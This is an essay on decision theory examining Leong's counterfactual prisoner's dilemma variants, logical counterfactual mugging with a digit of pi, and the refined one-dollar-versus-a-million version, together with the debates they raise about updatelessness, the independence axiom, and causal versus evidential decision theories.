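A commenter on Demski's post raised a different objection to such theories, that an agent wouldn't keep one for long. Suppose the agent is offered a chance today to become one that will pay in a counterfactual mugging tomorrow. The coin hasn't been tossed yet, so it should accept by ordinary expected utility theory. Demski replied that full updatelessness might be impossible to combine with uncertainty about mathematics. We might then have to settle for a theory that is only partly updateless, or else give up the demand that an agent never want to replace its own theory. The commenter's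 argument gives an agent a good reason, before the coin lands, to become one that pays. But it is a version of the argument from pre-commitment, so it doesn't answer Leong's original question.

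## Do Leong's later versions make the argument stronger?

Leong published two more versions of the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. In September 2020 he replaced the coin with a mathematical fact, and in March 2026 he changed the stakes so that an agent that refuses loses a lot instead of missing a gain. The 2020 version extends the argument to uncertainty about mathematics, though only for agents that can't do the relevant calculation. The 2026 version makes refusing look much worse, but it also strengthens the correlation objection.

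### The 10,000th digit of pi

Logical counterfactual mugging replaces the coin with the parity of the 10,000th digit of pi, which you can't work out. Omega tells you the digit is even and asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you are someone who pays on hearing "even". Leong again made the problem symmetric, so that Omega asks for $100 whichever parity it reports and gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on hearing the other one.

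The difficulty is that if the digit is even, it is logically impossible for it to be odd, whereas we usually think that a coin that landed heads could have landed tails. Leong at first assumed that this ruled out a logical version, but then noticed that in a deterministic universe the coin could not have landed tails either. You can't find the contradiction in "the coin landed tails" because you lack information about the world, or the one in "the digit is odd" because you lack computing power. He granted that a difference remains, because we can describe two consistent worlds that fit what you know about the coin, but we can't do this for the digit.

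Leong therefore treated the agent as a program that takes an input and returns an output, and defined Omega's prediction as what the program would return if it received the message "the digit is odd". This definition doesn't require supposing that the digit is odd. The message describes an impossible situation, but an agent can still receive it, just as you can read a false sentence. The same approach helps with Parfit's hitchhiker. If a person never pays, a perfect predictor never drives them into town, so it is unclear what it means to ask what they would do there. We can still ask how they would respond to an input that represents being in town. With Omega's prediction defined this way, always paying earns $9,900 and never paying earns nothing, as with the coin.

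This definition also avoids a problem that a reader of *Two Types of Updatelessness* found in logical counterfactual mugging. In the reader's formal version, when the digit is odd, Omega pays if it can prove the statement "if the digit is even, the agent pays". But if Omega can prove that the digit is odd, it can prove this statement about every agent, because a conditional is true whenever its first half is false. Omega would then reward refusers too. An agent too weak to compute the digit can't rule this out, since it can't prove that the digit is hard to compute. Leong's version avoids the problem because its Omega doesn't reason from a premise about pi.

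A commenter on the 2020 version suggested dropping Omega and using a poker-like game that Scott Garrabrant, another decision theorist, had devised in 2018. Alice draws a high or a low card with equal probability, and may show it to Bob. Bob states his honest probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. If she shows a low card, she loses nothing. But Bob knows how she plays, so if she always shows low cards, he will be certain that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says ½ and she loses 25 cents every time.

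Alice should therefore hide a low card, even though showing it would save her 25 cents. We can add mathematical uncertainty by dealing the card with a pseudorandom generator that neither player can predict. According to *Counterfactual Mugging*, Garrabrant prefers this game because Nesov's problem feels like a trick, while Alice creates her own predicament in order to withhold information. Leong replied that in a single game Alice has no real reason to hide a low card unless Bob is a powerful predictor, but he agreed that Bob always predicts something coherent.

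The game is a good substitute for counterfactual mugging, but it doesn't help Leong's argument, because when Alice hides a low card, she gives up 25 cents to benefit an Alice who drew a high one. The commenter wasn't sure whether a similar trick would work for the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma.

### How much should the agent know?

An updateless agent chooses its policy from what it knew before the observation. It's clear when that was for a coin flip, but the agent could have worked out more about a digit of pi at any time, so one has to decide how much it should think before choosing. Demski gave the example of a mugging that depends on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime. If the agent runs many primality tests first, it may learn the answer and refuse. If it thinks too little, it may not understand the problem and may do something random. Demski saw no clear line between too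 much thinking and too little.

Another reader suggested that the agent should reason from Omega's uncertainty, by modelling how Omega chose which mathematical fact to use. Someone objected that some muggings are bad deals. You wouldn't give up $10 for the sake of $1 million in a world you consider incredibly unlikely, just because Omega considered it likely. The reader then agreed that you shouldn't always pay, and added the example of an Omega that searches for complicated false statements to mug people with.

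The symmetric version avoids much of this. Let *e* be the probability the agent gives to an even digit when it chooses its policy. In logical counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying has an expected value of (1 − *e*) × $10,000 − *e* × $100. This is $4,950 if *e* is 0.5, $910 if *e* is 0.9, and −$49.50 if *e* is 0.995, so the thinking an agent does before it chooses a policy can change whether paying is worthwhile. In Leong's version, always paying beats never paying whatever *e* is. Demski made the general point in 2018 that choices which stay good however the probabilities change are "much more objectively good".

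But an agent that can compute the digit has a better option than always paying. Suppose it finds that the digit is even. If it then hears "odd", it knows that it is in one of Omega's predictions, because the real Omega doesn't lie. So it can pay on hearing "odd", refuse on hearing "even", and collect $10,000. This resembles the strategy based on the coin's extra spin, which Leong blocked by having Omega toss the coin out of sight. He can't hide a digit of pi from an agent with enough computing power, so he has to assume that the agent can't compute it. Even then, an agent more than about 99% confident of the digit's parity would expect to do better by refusing on the likelier parity.

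Leong also wanted to conclude that you should pay in logical counterfactual mugging. This step is weaker than in the coin version, because a fair coin has even odds, while nothing about the 10,000th digit of pi determines what odds an agent should start with.

### One dollar against a million

In *The Refined Counterfactual Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Leong put the events in this order:

1. Omega flips a coin.
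2. Omega predicts what you would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, writes the prediction down and seals it in an envelope.
3. Omega tells you the result and explains the whole scenario, including what is still to come.
4. Omega asks whether you will pay $1.
5. You decide.
6. Omega opens the envelope. If it predicted that you would have refused, it does $1 million of damage to you.

| Policy | If heads | If tails |
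|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads, pay on tails | −$1 | −$1 |
| Pay on heads, refuse on tails | −$1,000,001 | $0 |
| Refuse on heads, pay on tails | $0 | −$1,000,001 |
| Refuse on heads, refuse on tails | −$1,000,000 | −$1,000,000 |

These payoffs are ranked in the same order as the original ones, so this is still a prisoner's dilemma between the you who sees heads and the you who sees tails. Leong admitted that the changes might seem trivial, but he thought small details affect whether a thought experiment spreads. He had built the original as a symmetric counterfactual mugging, but this was less help in explaining it than he had hoped.

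The price is now a millionth of what is at stake, down from a hundredth. The refuser also ends up much worse off than if Omega had never appeared, whereas before they only missed a prize. This second change doesn't affect the logic for someone who values every dollar equally, because adding $1 million to every entry in the table gives the original problem with a price of $1 and a prize of $1 million.

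### What is the refined version an argument against?

LessWrong's *Decision theory* dates the refined version to 11 March 2026, three days after the post that prompted it, Ihor Kendiukhov's *On The Independence Axiom* (2026). Kendiukhov discusses the usual argument for maximising expected utility, which rests on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They proved that if your preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms, you choose as if you were maximising the average of some utility function. Kendiukhov wants to drop the independence axiom, under which, if you prefer gamble A to gamble B, you must also prefer "some chance of A, otherwise C" to "the same chance of B, otherwise C", whatever C is.

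Suppose you prefer a guaranteed $40 to a 50% chance of $100. If a coin toss now decides whether you get your choice or nothing, then by the axiom you should prefer a 50% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $100. People often break this rule. In the best-known case, the Allais paradox, most people prefer a guaranteed €1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of €1 million, a 10% chance of €5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet most also prefer a 10% chance of €5 million to an 11% chance of €1 million. The second pair is the first with an 89% chance of €1 million removed from both options, so under the axiom the preference shouldn't change. Kendiukhov argues that switching is rational.

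Kendiukhov also discusses a 1988 result by Peter Hammond, who derived independence from two assumptions. The first is that you carry out the plans you make. The second, which decision theorists call consequentialism, is that you always choose by considering only what is still possible. Kendiukhov keeps the first assumption and drops the second. He connects this with a complaint Garrabrant made in 2022, that every argument for utility he knew of assumes that after an observation you "stop caring about the possible worlds where that observation went differently". Leong's refined version targets this assumption. Leong compares refusing to pay with pressing a button that saves you a trivial amount and destroys a great deal of value in the other branch. If you don't care about the other branch, you press the button, and since you press it in both branches, you lose $1 million however the coin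 lands.

One commenter told Kendiukhov that giving up consequentialism means forgoing money, because you take an option you like less than another available one. Leong's problem is a good reply, because although paying leaves you a dollar worse off with the prediction held fixed, a person who never pays loses a million.

We can reject branch-by-branch evaluation without giving up the independence axiom if we treat whole policies as the objects of preference. An agent that values every dollar equally and ranks the four policies by their average payoff satisfies the axiom completely, and it pays Omega. Another commenter made the same point about UDT, which may break the axiom in single choices but "still obeys independence when choosing a policy". Kendiukhov accepted that this might be right, and said he mainly objected to applying the axiom to individual choices, as economists normally do.

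When Leong offered him the refined version, Kendiukhov answered that it challenges CDT more directly than it challenges independence. Elsewhere in the discussion, he separated two questions: how to value a given spread of possible outcomes, and which spread goes with each act. The independence axiom concerns the first, while CDT, EDT, FDT and UDT disagree about the second. Leong's problem bears on the second question, because the dispute is over whether refusing leads to the $1 million loss, and nobody needs unusual attitudes to risk to prefer losing $1.

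### Threats, missing selves and imperfect predictors

A commenter pointed out that the new stakes turn Omega's bribe into a threat, which raises an objection that the original avoided. The commenter attributed to Yudkowsky the view that you should give in to bribes but not to threats, because giving in to either encourages more of them, and you want more bribes and fewer threats. *On Functional Decision Theory* reports that, under FDT, a blackmail victim should refuse and let the secret come out. Leong called the commenter's objection a good point and asked readers to assume that no one will ever know what you did, that you can't discourage Omega, and that it will never do anything like this again.

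These assumptions answer the objection, since refusing then has no deterrent effect. But they give the reader more conditions to remember, and a price of $1 for a prize of $1 million would have made refusing almost as striking without them.

A different reader thought that no one is ever punished in Leong's scenario, because punishment depends entirely on the self who saw the other result, and that self doesn't exist. Leong's first reply made matters worse, because he agreed that the damage happens only in the hypothetical branch and appealed to the symmetry between the branches. Another commenter correctly answered that Omega's prediction is about a hypothetical choice, but the prediction and the damage both occur in the actual branch. Someone who announces that they would refuse in any branch should expect Omega to have predicted it. The reader then wondered whether they had misunderstood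 the problem, and Leong admitted that he had probably added to the confusion by editing the wording as he went.

The envelope makes this much easier to see, since it is a real object that contains an actual prediction. It also helps the causal decision theorist's case. Omega sealed the envelope before speaking to you, so nothing you do now can change the prediction, and paying costs you $1 whatever Omega predicted.

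Perfect prediction may not be coherent. A commenter asked whether Omega is immune to the halting problem. No program can determine for every program whether it will stop, and your strategy might involve predicting Omega while Omega is predicting you. Leong suggested a time limit, after which Omega would count you as refusing. The commenter replied that the question would then be what an imperfect reasoner should do, and that the answer depends on how the reasoner is imperfect.

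A simpler answer is that Omega needn't be perfect. Suppose it predicts payers and refusers correctly with the same probability *r*. Someone who always pays expects to lose $1 + (1 − *r*) × $1,000,000, and someone who always refuses expects to lose *r* × $1,000,000. Paying is better if *r* is above 50.00005%, whereas in the original problem *r* had to be above 50.5%. If Omega is right 51% of the time, the payer expects to lose $490,001 and the refuser $510,000. This is an advantage of the new stakes, because a predictor barely better than chance is easy to believe in. But Leong loses the guarantee, since a payer can now suffer the damage if Omega mispredicts them.

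### Do the higher stakes answer the objections?

One commenter objected that the refined version shows only that someone can design a scenario to exploit CDT, not that UDT always does at least as well. Someone replied that it makes no sense to ask whether one theory dominates another until we say which problems we are considering. This is right, and it applies to UDT too, because an Omega that did $1 million of damage to everyone who would pay in Leong's problem would harm the updateless agent but not the causal one.

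The commenter accepted the correction but asked what defenders of CDT who already know that they lose to Omega should learn from the new version. They can probably learn little from it. Oesterheld and Conitzer had already described a single choice in which an agent following CDT willingly accepts an expected loss, in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021). They extended it to a Dutch book, a series of choices that together guarantee a loss. A causal decision theorist who kept the theory after reading that paper is unlikely to abandon it because Leong's Omega charges more for refusing.

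The new stakes also make the correlation objection stronger. For an evidential agent that cares only about its own branch, the link between its two choices now has to exceed only one in a million, down from one percentage point. Pressing Leong's button saves this agent a dollar, but it is also evidence that the other self pressed it, which would mean $1 million of damage in the agent's own branch, so the agent has good reason not to press. Almost anyone who sees any connection between their two choices will pay, even if they don't care about the other branch. Those who still refuse either see practically no connection or follow CDT and ignore it. To give an evidential agent a reason to refuse, Leong would have had to raise the price towards $1 million instead of cutting it to $1.
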